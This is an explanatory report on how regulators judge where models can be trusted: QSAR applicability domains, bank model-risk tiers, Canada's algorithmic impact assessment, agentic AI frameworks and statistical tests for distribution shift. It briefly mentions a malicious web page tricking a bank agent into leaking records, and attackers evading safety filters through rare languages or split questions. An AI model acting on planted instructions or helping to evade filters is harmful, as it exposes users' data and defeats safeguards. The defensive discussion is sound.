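REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), allows a company to use a QSAR result "instead of testing" under four conditions (Annex XI, section 1.3). The model must have established scientific validity, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the result must be adequate for classifying and labelling the substance or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method properly. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, advises that one valid prediction can be enough to fill a data gap.

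EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, sets the same condition about the domain as REACH but is stricter about what a prediction can be used to prove. REACH allows a QSAR result to indicate either that a substance has a dangerous property or that it lacks one. Under biocides law, ECHA explains, a result may indicate only that the substance has one.

These conditions look stable for now. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The REACH Regulation* lists the consolidated text of October 2025 as the latest version. According to National Law Review, in April 2026 the Commission dropped its long-delayed proposal to revise REACH and plans instead to simplify the annexes through secondary legislation. The QSAR conditions are in an annex, so the Commission could change them this way.

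### The OECD principles

REACH does not explain how to judge a model's validity or draw its domain. For that, regulators use principles from the OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries. Its members agreed in 2004 that a QSAR model for regulatory use should have:

1. *A defined endpoint*, meaning a precise statement of the property it predicts, such as the concentration that kills half the fish in a set time.
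2. *An unambiguous algorithm*, so that others can reproduce the prediction.
3. *A stated applicability domain*, so that users can tell which substances the model suits.
4. *Suitable performance figures*, which show how well the model matches its training data and how well it predicts other substances.
5. *A mechanistic interpretation, if possible*, such as a chemical reason why a certain group of atoms damages DNA.

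Developers should measure a model's performance within the domain they have defined for it. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) notes that a narrower domain generally gives better performance. A developer can therefore improve a model's score by excluding difficult substances from the domain, but then fewer companies can use the model.

The OECD wrote its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* because experience had shown that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. The framework added four principles for individual predictions: the input must be correct, the substance must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. An assessor rates the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high, and gives more weight to the critical elements. The framework applies to any modelling technique, including machine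 learning. The current second edition (2024) adds a reporting form for results that combine several predictions.

### Four ways to draw the domain

The OECD does not prescribe a method. The simplest one records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor among the training substances and accepts any new substance whose values all fall within those ranges. This can admit substances unlike any in the training set. For example, if all the heavy training molecules were oily and all the light ones dissolved in water, a heavy molecule that dissolves in water would still fall within the ranges for both weight and solubility.

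*Leverage* measures how far a substance lies from the centre of the training set, taking account of how widely the training substances spread and how their descriptors vary together. For substance i it is

h_i = x_iᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i,

where x_i contains the substance's descriptor values, with a 1 added for the model's constant term, and X is the table of the same values for all the training substances. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* uses the customary warning level,

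h* = 3(p + 1)/n,

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training substances. The average leverage in the training set is (p + 1)/n, so a substance is outside the domain if its leverage is more than three times the average.

With a single descriptor, the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

Suppose developers trained a fish-toxicity model on 50 substances whose log Kow averages 3, with squared deviations that add up to 98. The warning level for leverage is 3 × 2/50 = 0.12. A solvent with a log Kow of 5 has a leverage of 1/50 + 4/98, or about 0.06, and is inside the model's domain, while one with a log Kow of 7 has a leverage of 1/50 + 16/98, or about 0.18, and is outside it. The domain's upper limit is a log Kow of about 6.1.

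The factor of three is only a convention. *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones*, a drug-design paper, uses 2.5, which would lower the warning level in this example to 0.10. A solvent with a log Kow of 6 has a leverage of about 0.11, so it would be inside the domain with a factor of three but outside it with a factor of 2.5.

Leverage can also miss a gap in the middle of the data. If half of the 50 training substances had a log Kow of 1.6 and the other half 4.4, the mean would still be 3 and the squared deviations would still add up to 98. A new substance at exactly 3 would have the lowest possible leverage, 0.02, even though no training substance had a log Kow near 3.

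A method that compares the new substance with individual training substances can find such holes. Software lists the structural features of two molecules and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 20 features, the other has 22, and they share 14, this *Tanimoto similarity* is 14/28 = 0.5. *GenoITS*, a workflow for predicting damage to genetic material, uses a threshold of 0.528, so this pair would fall just short. But GenoITS also applies three methods based on descriptors, and counts a substance as inside if it passes any of the four. A stricter regulator could require it to pass all four.

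Two molecules can be very similar overall even though only one carries a reactive group that damages DNA. Developers can therefore also list the structural fragments in the training set and flag any new substance that contains a fragment not on the list. The OECD considers this check particularly important when a model that works by recognising dangerous fragments predicts no effect, because the model may never have been trained on the relevant fragment. This weakness is also a good reason for the caution in the biocides law.

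### Errors inside and outside the domain

If a domain is useful, predictions should be worse outside it. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR*, tested this on two models that predict how strongly a substance builds up in living things. Both models were trained on the same 378 substances, and each used five descriptors. The table gives results for 108 substances from another source. "Extra error" is the typical error outside the domain minus the typical error inside it, on a scale where 1 is a factor of ten. Both models had a typical error of about 0.6 on test substances from their original data set.

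| Method | Model 2: number outside | Model 2: extra error | Model 5: number outside | Model 5: extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor ranges | 2 | +1.80 | 1 | +0.04 |
| Distance from the centre (closely related to leverage) | 5 | +0.16 | 6 | −0.28 |
| Distance to the five nearest training substances | 13 | +1.34 | 7 | +0.13 |
| Smallest convex shape around the training set | 31 | +0.37 | 21 | +0.05 |
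| Density of training substances | 46 | +0.37 | 47 | +0.46 |

Errors were larger outside the domain in nine of the ten cases, but the methods gave very different boundaries for the domain. For Model 2, they placed between 2 and 46 of the same 108 substances outside. Some of the differences in error are also based on very few substances, so the +1.80 for descriptor ranges is weak evidence. In the one exception, Model 5 predicted the six substances outside the domain better than those inside. The density method gave a clear difference for both models, but it placed more than 40 percent of the substances outside each model's domain, so a company that relied on it could not have used the models for those substances. Sahigara and colleagues recommend comparing the results of all available methods, since none suits every case.

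The number of cases that count as inside a model's domain depends on the cut-off as well as the method. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) describes software that invents fragrance molecules and keeps those that a QSAR rates as very likely to have a smell. Of 18,992 such molecules, 93.0 percent were inside the domain at a cut-off of 0.2465 and 55.7 percent at 0.40.

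*ToxLens* (2026), a more recent study covering several kinds of toxicity, sorted test molecules by their similarity to the training set and found that performance declined gradually as similarity fell. The average AUROC was 0.86 for the most similar quarter of molecules and 0.77 for the least similar quarter. The model's predicted probabilities also became less accurate, as the average calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.13. The effect varied with the property being predicted. AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.71 for binding to an oestrogen receptor but changed little for the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria. *ToxLens* therefore treats similarity as a guide to average performance, not as a rule for any single molecule.

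Distance from the training data also doesn't show why data are missing, which a reviewer would want to know. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, points out that two compounds can be equally far from the training data even though chemists have hardly explored the region around one and have repeatedly abandoned the region around the other after finding safety problems.

A substance inside the domain can still be unsafe, because the domain shows only where the smell predictions are reliable, not whether a molecule is harmful to inhale. In the fragrance study, 81.1 percent of the chemically reactive molecules that the screening identified were inside the domain.

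### Substances outside the domain

Under section 1.3, a prediction for a substance outside the domain cannot replace a test, so the company has to test the substance or find other evidence, such as experiments on cells or data from closely related substances. The OECD advises assessors not to consider such a prediction further without a valid justification, for example that the test is technically impossible but the assessment still requires a number. QSAR results are generally only one part of the evidence used to assess damage to genetic material, according to the UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*.

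Many cases are less clear. A substance may lie close to the boundary, or the developer's definition may be too vague to apply. The OECD then has the assessor decide by looking more closely at reliability, including how well the model predicts known results for similar substances. The assessor can also give more credit to a prediction for a substance that is formally outside the boundary if laboratories have tested its close relatives since the developers built the model, and the model predicts those results well.

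The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) recommends that QSARs replace the standard test for acute fish toxicity in the short term, but only for chemicals shown to be within the model's applicability domain. Existing models generally cover organic chemicals with a log Kow of up to about 6, but not inorganic chemicals, nanomaterials or compounds that contain both metal and organic parts. For those, a company might use a test on fish gill cells, although that test has its own applicability domain. The Commission adds that regulators still need guidance on handling substances outside the models' domain.

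The applicability domain is an operating limit on the model under the fourfold test. Suppose two companies each register a solvent in the same yearly quantity and for the same use. REACH sets their information duties mainly by tonnage, so both must report its toxicity to fish. If one solvent is inside the domain of a good model and the other is outside it, the first company can submit a prediction, while the second has to find stronger evidence. The coverage gap changes how much work an acceptable answer takes, though both companies must answer the same questions. The OECD would also have assessors re-examine a model if someone wants to use it for a different regulatory purpose, which is a form of reassessment trigger.

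### Why the check works for chemicals

Chemical regulators can make this check because every substance is described by the same list of descriptors, so they can locate it relative to the training set. Each model is also used to answer one defined question, so a single domain can be enough. Requests to a general-purpose language model have no agreed list of measurable properties, and one conversation may move from tax to medication to a broken boiler. An assessor would need a separate domain for each kind of question and would have to decide which features of a request affect the answer's reliability.

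Assessors also need to know what was in the training set, but this information is often incomplete for chemical models. The OECD says that the original studies are rarely available and that some developers keep their data confidential, so authorities have to decide how much disclosure is enough. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which examined models of thyroid disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37 percent. But a QSAR's training set may contain only a few hundred substances, which a developer can list and an assessor can read through. A large language model's training data are far too extensive for anyone to read, and developers usually disclose little more than a summary.

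Narrower AI systems fall between these cases. The chest X-ray program answers a fixed list of questions, and its developer has the X-rays used to train it. An assessor could compare a new hospital's patients and scanners with those in the training set if the records were good enough, but nobody has settled on a short list of descriptors for an X-ray.

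## What sets the tier for bank models, government decisions and AI agents?

Banks could copy the check that chemical regulators use more easily than hospitals could, because a credit model uses the same kinds of data for every borrower, such as income, debts and missed payments. The UK's bank regulator has defined the range of a model's data and warned banks about going beyond it. But banks mostly rank their models by how much money depends on them and how complicated they are. Canada's government ranks automated decisions mainly by their effect on people. Official frameworks for AI agents focus on what an agent is allowed to do, and the companies that build the most powerful models look at the harm a model could help someone cause.

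### Ranking models by the money that depends on them

*Model risk* is the chance that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. Suppose a bank has lent £500 million to small firms and estimates its losses with

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount lent.

If the model predicts that 2 percent of a £500 million loan portfolio will default, and the bank loses 40 percent of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is £4 million. If the true default rate is 5 percent, the expected loss is £10 million, so the bank has underestimated its losses by £6 million. On a £5 million portfolio, the same error would underestimate losses by £60,000. A bank with hundreds of models and a small team to check them will want to start with the model for the larger portfolio.

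Banks therefore keep an inventory of their models and give each one a tier. People who did not build a model then *validate* it, which means checking its logic, data and results. Higher-tier models get more frequent and more demanding checks.

For fifteen years, US banks managed model risk under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the new guidance, a model's *materiality* depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio. Its *inherent risk* depends on its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and any "data constraints". A bank judges the model's overall risk by considering its inherent risk in light of its materiality.

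A bank could treat a coverage gap as a data constraint, which would let coverage influence the model's rating, but the regulators do not tell banks to do this. Their advice on using models addresses the gap more directly. If a bank extends a model beyond its original application, they recommend that it consider further analysis of the new use and review its controls. A bank that built its model on established bakeries and garages, and now wants to score software start-ups, would have to ask whether one year of accounts from a start-up means the same thing as three years from an established firm. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

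Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from this guidance, though they can act if weak model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because the technology is new and changing fast. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agreed that the old framework did not fit such systems but warned of danger in removing it without a replacement.

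### The UK's operating boundaries

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023). They have applied since May 2024 to firms permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. In the detailed text, *Model risk management principles for banks*, the PRA expects firms to rate every model for materiality and complexity. Materiality covers how much money or how many customers are involved and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Complexity covers data quality, the method and how heavily the firm uses the model. For newer techniques, it can also include how well people can understand the model and whether it relies on unstructured data, such as satellite images.

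The PRA then defines a model's *operating boundaries* as the range of the sample data that developers used to estimate it, including how the variables varied together. For example, developers might estimate a mortgage model from years when unemployment ranged from 4 to 9 percent and interest rates from 0.5 to 6 percent, but high unemployment always came with low rates. A recession with 8 percent unemployment and 5.5 percent interest rates is within both ranges, but the data contain nothing like it. Leverage, the distance measure used for chemical models, can detect such a combination.

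According to the PRA, extrapolating beyond these boundaries "should be assumed to involve increased model risk", so a bank doesn't have to wait for bad predictions before treating the model as riskier. The bank records the boundaries in its model inventory, where it also compares the model's intended use with its actual use, but the PRA does not list them among the factors that set the tier. A validator reviewing the tier could consider them when judging the data, though this might vary between validators at different banks.

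The PRA lets a subsidiary rely on its parent's validation of a model only if the subsidiary checks that the data and assumptions are relevant to its own use. The validation must also be thorough enough for the tier the model would have at the subsidiary alone. A credit-card model that is minor for a global bank may be critical for its Maltese subsidiary. Moving the model can raise its tier because the subsidiary depends on it more, not because Maltese customers differ from those in the model's data.

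These principles are still current. The only change to SS1/23 in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) concerns how long newly approved firms have to comply. The PRA (2025) has also discussed with 21 firms how to apply the principles to AI.

### Canada's rating for financial models

Coverage can affect the tier in more ways under *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. It covers AI and machine learning and, unlike the US guidance, does not exclude generative systems. A model's rating must reflect both its vulnerabilities and the impact of its use. The factors include portfolio size, purpose, complexity or autonomy, effects on customers and the reliability of input data. Institutions may organise the factors in their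 own way, for example under "uncertainty and impact".

An insurer could naturally place the coverage gap under uncertainty. If it trained a claims model on city drivers and then sold policies to farmers, it could raise the model's risk rating before any farmer made a claim. OSFI would allow this but does not require it.

OSFI also expects institutions to review ratings regularly and after certain events, such as a fall in performance or a material change in a model's use or data. Using a model for new customers can therefore lead a firm to reconsider the model's tier as well as repeat its tests. A higher rating would bring more frequent review and monitoring, more documentation and more senior approval. It could also help justify limits on the model's use.

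Other duties apply at every rating, though less strictly for low-risk models. The training data should represent the target population and be consistent with the data the model receives in use. Monitoring should check that the model is still within its original scope. These checks also matter to the tier, because the insurer's existing rating would be wrong if its staff noticed the farmers only after a year of bad results.

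### Canada's questionnaire for government decisions

Canadian federal departments use a different method to rate systems that make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires them to complete a questionnaire before a system goes into production and to publish the results. The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department takes to reduce that risk.

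The risk questions cover the project, the system's design, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. Officials choose from set answers that carry points, and the tool converts the total to a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. The final score determines which of four levels applies, and the directive sets the duties for each level.

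| Level | Score | Expected effect of decisions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | A plain-language explanation of how the system works |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Expert review, notice to applicants |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | As at II, plus a final decision by a person, staff training, a contingency plan and approval by the department's head |
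| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | As at III, with more expert review and approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a tool that screens disability claims scores 55 percent on risk, which puts it at Level III. If the department has earned 85 percent of the mitigation points, the risk score is reduced by 15 percent, to about 47 percent, and the tool moves to Level II. It is then allowed to reject claims without a person making the final decision.

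A few questions relate indirectly to coverage. In published versions of the questionnaire, officials say who collected the training data and who collected the data the system will receive in use. Different answers might reveal a gap, but the points depend on who each collector is, not on whether the two sets of data match. Officials also say whether the part of the organisation that will use the system is different from the one that developed it. A difference is a rough sign that conditions will change, and it counts towards the score.

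Officials must also say whether the system takes input from internet-connected devices and whether it has to analyse unstructured data, such as free text or images. A system that reads letters from the public can receive a much wider range of inputs than one that reads a form with fixed boxes, so these questions can raise the level of a more open system. But each is only one of 65, while several questions about reversibility, duration and effects on rights concern the size of the harm.

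Coverage also has an indirect effect in the other direction, through the mitigation questions. These ask, for instance, whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias and for managing outdated or unreliable data. A department earns points for having the process, regardless of what it finds. Two departments that both answer yes could get the same reduction even if one's data match its applicants closely and the other's match them badly.

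The directive requires departments to redo the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes (Government of Canada, 2021). If officials trained the disability tool on claims from Ontario and extend it to Quebec, where many claims are in French, the scope has changed. But most of the questionnaire answers would stay the same, so the tool would probably stay at the same level. Since it was amended in 2023, the directive has also required departments to review and update the assessment on a schedule. The department would then return to the questionnaire even if only the Ontario applicants had changed, but most of its answers would again stay the same.

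An expert reviewer may notice what the score misses. The Government of Canada (2025) lists university staff, civil-society researchers and outside firms among possible reviewers, and discusses consulting affected groups about reviews at Levels II to IV. But a reviewer examines a system only if it scores at Level II or above, so a poorly matched system at Level I can go into use without anyone outside the department examining it.

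### What an agent is allowed to do

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching, writing files or making payments. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Organisations that follow it consider how likely an agent is to fail and how much damage it could do, instead of using numbered tiers. The factors include the field of use and its tolerance for error, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, whether it can change records or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, and how much autonomy it has.

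Singapore recommends more care when an agent can use tools and outside systems. The authority advises organisations to give an agent only the access it needs and to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends testing agents in realistic environments and introducing them gradually, which helps to cover more situations before many people depend on them.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has partly filled the gap that the April guidance left. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI. The title follows an executive order from earlier that autumn that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, so the term covers ordinary chatbots too. The OCC says banks may classify systems by the potential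 consequences of failure, how much agency they give the system and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors, including reversibility, data sensitivity, the scope of the agent's permissions and its dependence on other systems. Consider three agents that run on the same model at one bank:

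- The first answers staff questions from a fixed set of internal policies.
- The second does the same but can also search the open web.
- The third works only with the bank's own approved invoices, and pays them without asking anyone.

On these factors, the third agent would probably get the most oversight, even though only the first works in a more closed environment. The second faces far more varied input, but it can only write answers for staff to read. Wider access mostly raises the classification when the agent can also do something harmful. If the second agent could also open customer records and send emails, a malicious web page might trick it into leaking the records, so its permissions and the sensitivity of the data would both raise its classification.

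Open access can still lead to extra controls without changing the tier. Morrison Foerster explains that banks may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its *attack surface*, the set of points where an attacker could get in. Banks may also prepare for outside agents that use their channels, such as a customer's shopping assistant that disputes a charge. The summary recommends monitoring for rare events that could do serious harm as well as for average performance. This suits an open environment because one unusual request may cause a large loss even when average performance is excellent.

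Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may record which tools and data an agent can use, what it must not do, and when staff should review or suspend it. The bank could use this record to set a coverage limit, for example by stopping the agent when it receives a contract in an untested language. The OCC's framework is guidance for examiners and creates no enforceable duties for banks.

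### Dangerous capabilities in developers' frameworks

The largest AI developers use another kind of tier for their own models, based on capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. They test whether a model has these capabilities and require stronger safeguards if it does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

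Anthropic applied its own version in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and tighter filters on questions about weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. The filters applied whether a customer used the model to tutor schoolchildren or review contracts.

Unlike a tier based on application domain, this classification stays the same whatever field the model is used in. Developers cannot know who will use a general-purpose model, and a person who wants help with a weapon will not be honest about the purpose. The EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models has a similar rationale.

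Capability tiers also differ from training coverage because they address the danger that a system will perform a harmful task well, rather than the risk that it will perform an unfamiliar one badly. The two can call for opposite changes in oversight. Adding thousands of virology papers to a model's training data widens its coverage and gives a university laboratory better grounds to rely on it for virology, but it could also push the model over a biological-weapons threshold.

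Training coverage still matters for the safeguards. A filter learns from examples of dangerous requests, and attackers look for requests unlike any of those examples, perhaps by writing in a rare language or splitting one question into twenty harmless ones. Developers therefore hire people to attack the filters before release. If the filters perform poorly, the developer can delay the release or restrict it to vetted customers. The model's capability level stays the same, because it depends on what the model could do if the filters failed.

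### The fourfold test

| | Bank rules | Canada's questionnaire | Agent frameworks | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier criterion | Mainly materiality and complexity; OSFI leaves room for coverage | Mainly impact on people; a few questions on data sources and input | Consequences, permissions, autonomy | Dangerous capability |
| Requirement within a tier | Data suited to the use; independent validation | Data checks; expert review from Level II | Realistic tests; limits on access | Safeguards that withstand new attacks |
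| Reassessment trigger | New use or changed data | Change in functionality or scope; scheduled review | Material change | New or substantially more capable model |
| Operating limit | Approved uses; the PRA's operating boundaries | None based on coverage | Permitted tools and actions | Restricted access or release |

Suppose a Canadian bank has two credit models with the same purpose, the same method and $2 billion of loans each. One scores the kind of borrowers it was trained on, while the other scores recent immigrants whose foreign credit records are missing from the training data. Under E-23, the bank could give the second model a higher rating because of its uncertainty, or it could give both the same rating and demand more evidence for the second. In the UK, the PRA would expect a bank to recognise the extra risk, but it could keep both models in the same tier.

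### What an auditor can check

These criteria are used partly because people other than the developer can check them. A bank's accounts show how much money a model covers. A journalist or an applicant's lawyer can use a department's published answers to dispute its claim that a decision is easily reversed. An examiner can tell from an agent's access settings whether it can make payments. A coverage gap is harder to check because the examiner would need the training data and a way to compare it with present customers, and a bank that buys its model may have neither. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but it still expects banks to understand the data behind the product.

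The other reason is that checks should be proportionate to the possible loss. It makes sense to spend more on checking a £500 million model than a £5 million one, but this works less well when a bank first uses a model in a new market. A pilot for start-ups may begin with a few loans and a low materiality rating, just when the bank has the least evidence about those borrowers. The US regulators would have the bank watch for conditions that could make a minor model material, but by the time the portfolio is large enough for full validation, the bank may already have made most of the loans.

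Tiers are also harder to audit than they seem when institutions rate themselves. Banks choose how to measure complexity, and government officials answer the questions that determine their own department's workload. Partly for this reason, the PRA asks for independent reassessment of each model's tier, and Canada relies partly on publishing the results. The problem is harder to solve for capability thresholds, because a developer runs many of the tests on its own model and loses sales if the result delays a release. An outside auditor can repeat those tests only if the developer gives it access.

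## Can the gap between training and deployment be measured?

An examiner who had a developer's training data and a sample of the cases the system now handles would still need to express the difference between them as a number. Statisticians have good ways to do this for images, forms and short texts. It is much harder to use that number to estimate an upper limit on the system's errors, and there is no agreed way to calculate the number for general-purpose language models.

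### Distances between two datasets

The simplest method compares one feature at a time. For a numerical feature such as age, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each dataset that falls below each value and reports the largest difference. If 60 percent of the first hospital's patients are under 50, against 35 percent of the second's, and no other age gives a wider difference, the statistic is 0.25. The test is easy to explain to a court, but an examiner who tests 20 unrelated features, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one unless they tighten the threshold. The test also misses changes in how features combine, such as the unfamiliar mix of unemployment and interest rates in the mortgage example.

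A single pixel means little, so researchers usually use a neural network to condense each image into a shorter list of numbers before comparing training and deployment data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared early methods and got the best results by condensing the data with an already trained classifier and then applying a statistical test.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features together. It needs a *kernel*, a formula that gives any two inputs a similarity score, such as 1 for identical films and almost 0 for very different ones. Then

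MMD² = (average score within the training data) − 2 × (average score across the two datasets) + (average score within the deployment data).

Suppose the average similarity score is 0.6 for two training films, 0.5 for two deployment films, and 0.3 for one film from each set. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the score across the two sets were 0.55, MMD² would be 0. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* applies this measure to chest X-rays after condensing each film into 512 numbers. To test whether a distance could be due to chance, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, pooled 200 films from each dataset, shuffled them into two new groups of 200, and recalculated the distance, repeating the shuffle 999 times. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as the real one, the datasets probably differ.

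Another method is to train a second program, a *domain classifier*, to guess which dataset an input came from. The examiner mixes equal numbers of training and deployment films, labels each with its origin, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its error rate e on the rest. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show how to turn that error into a distance:

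proxy distance = 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier with an error of 0.5 does no better than a coin toss and gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared single-feature tests, a kernel test and a domain classifier on 130,486 retinal images, simulating changes in who was being screened for diabetic eye disease. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the domain classifier detected every simulated change in image quality or in patients' other eye diseases. Only the domain classifier detected a change in the balance of men and women, which a person cannot see in a retinal image, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79 percent of the time. Changes in the mix of patients can matter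 a great deal, because the diagnostic model in the same experiment caught between 50 and 79 percent of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity.

The distance depends on the classifier that measures it. When Koch and colleagues replaced their deep network with a shallow one, the detection rate for a change in image quality fell from 100 to 18 percent. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example where a linear classifier fails to separate two datasets and a nonlinear one mostly succeeds, so the same pair has two different distances. A rule that sets a threshold on the distance would therefore also have to specify the classifier. Otherwise a developer could choose a weak one and report a small gap.

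These distances measure distribution shift in the inputs, which isn't quite the coverage gap either. They can also pick up differences that have no effect on the system's outputs. Badea and colleagues altered the internal numbers that two chest X-ray classifiers use to represent each film, but only in directions that the final layer doesn't use. Every output stayed the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Monitoring the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and monitoring the outputs raised none.

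### A limit on deployment error

Ben-David and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often a classifier can err in deployment. Leaving out a term for sample size, it is

deployment error ≤ training-side error + ½ × divergence + λ.

Training-side error is the error rate on data like the training data. The divergence is related to the proxy distance, but it must account for every way two classifiers of the chosen type could disagree more often on one dataset than on the other. λ (lambda) is the lowest combined error any single classifier of that type could achieve on both datasets. If λ is large, no single classifier of that type works well at both hospitals, and good results at the first are weak evidence of good results at the second.

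Suppose the X-ray program errs on 5 percent of films from its own hospital, and λ is 0.04. If we use the proxy distance as the divergence, the limits are:

| Domain classifier's error | Proxy distance | Upper limit on deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 49% |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 89% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 109% |

A coin toss is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, so only the limit in the first row is much use. Real hospitals probably belong near the bottom of the table, because Zech and colleagues' network recognised almost every NIH film as coming from the NIH. The true limits are also looser than the table shows, because the proxy distance can only underestimate the divergence.

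A small sample makes the bound looser still. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled Amazon reviews for each product type, using a simple linear classifier based on 1,600 words and word pairs. With those figures, the term the theorem adds for sample size is between 9 and 10 at 95 percent confidence, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews for each product type. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical limits, and they used the theory to compare product types instead.

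More unlabelled data would shrink that term, but the examiner cannot use it to estimate λ. That requires knowing how often the best joint classifier errs at the second hospital, which in turn requires correct diagnoses for that hospital's films. With enough of those diagnoses, the examiner could count the program's mistakes directly and would not need the bound. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for product reviews, which is reasonable because people praise a book and a toaster in much the same words. The assumption is riskier for pneumonia, because hospitals may label identical films differently.

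A small distance can be badly misleading if λ is unknown. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an artificial example in which training and deployment cases alternate along a line. The correct answer is "no" for every training case and "yes" for every deployment case. Each allowed classifier cuts the line at one point and answers "yes" on the left and "no" on the right. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the distance between the datasets is only 0.002, because any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of both. But a classifier that fits the training data perfectly gets at least 99.9 percent of the deployment cases wrong. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the example rules out a general guarantee based on small distances alone.

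Later researchers have tried to make such bounds practical. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound on real data, and 22 of the bounds contained a term that nobody can estimate without deployment labels or further assumptions. They then tested four bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. In their basic form, all four gave maximum error rates above 100 percent. A refinement that sets aside part of the training data made some of the bounds low enough to be informative. But the result assumes that the correct answer for a given image is the same in training and deployment, and that every kind of image in deployment also occurs in training. Because of the second assumption, the guarantee is unavailable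 when new kinds of input appear.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) presents the most promising method. It trains a simple "critic" to agree with the program on training-side data and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment data, which needs no labels. Suppose the program errs on 5 percent of training-side films, and the critic disagrees with it on 4 percent of those films and 24 percent of deployment films. Adding the 20-point difference to the 5 percent error rate gives an upper limit of 25 percent on deployment error, plus about 3 points for sampling error if there are 10,000 films on each side. The limit held in almost every case on a wide range of image benchmarks, and was still informative when accuracy had fallen by as much as 70 percent.

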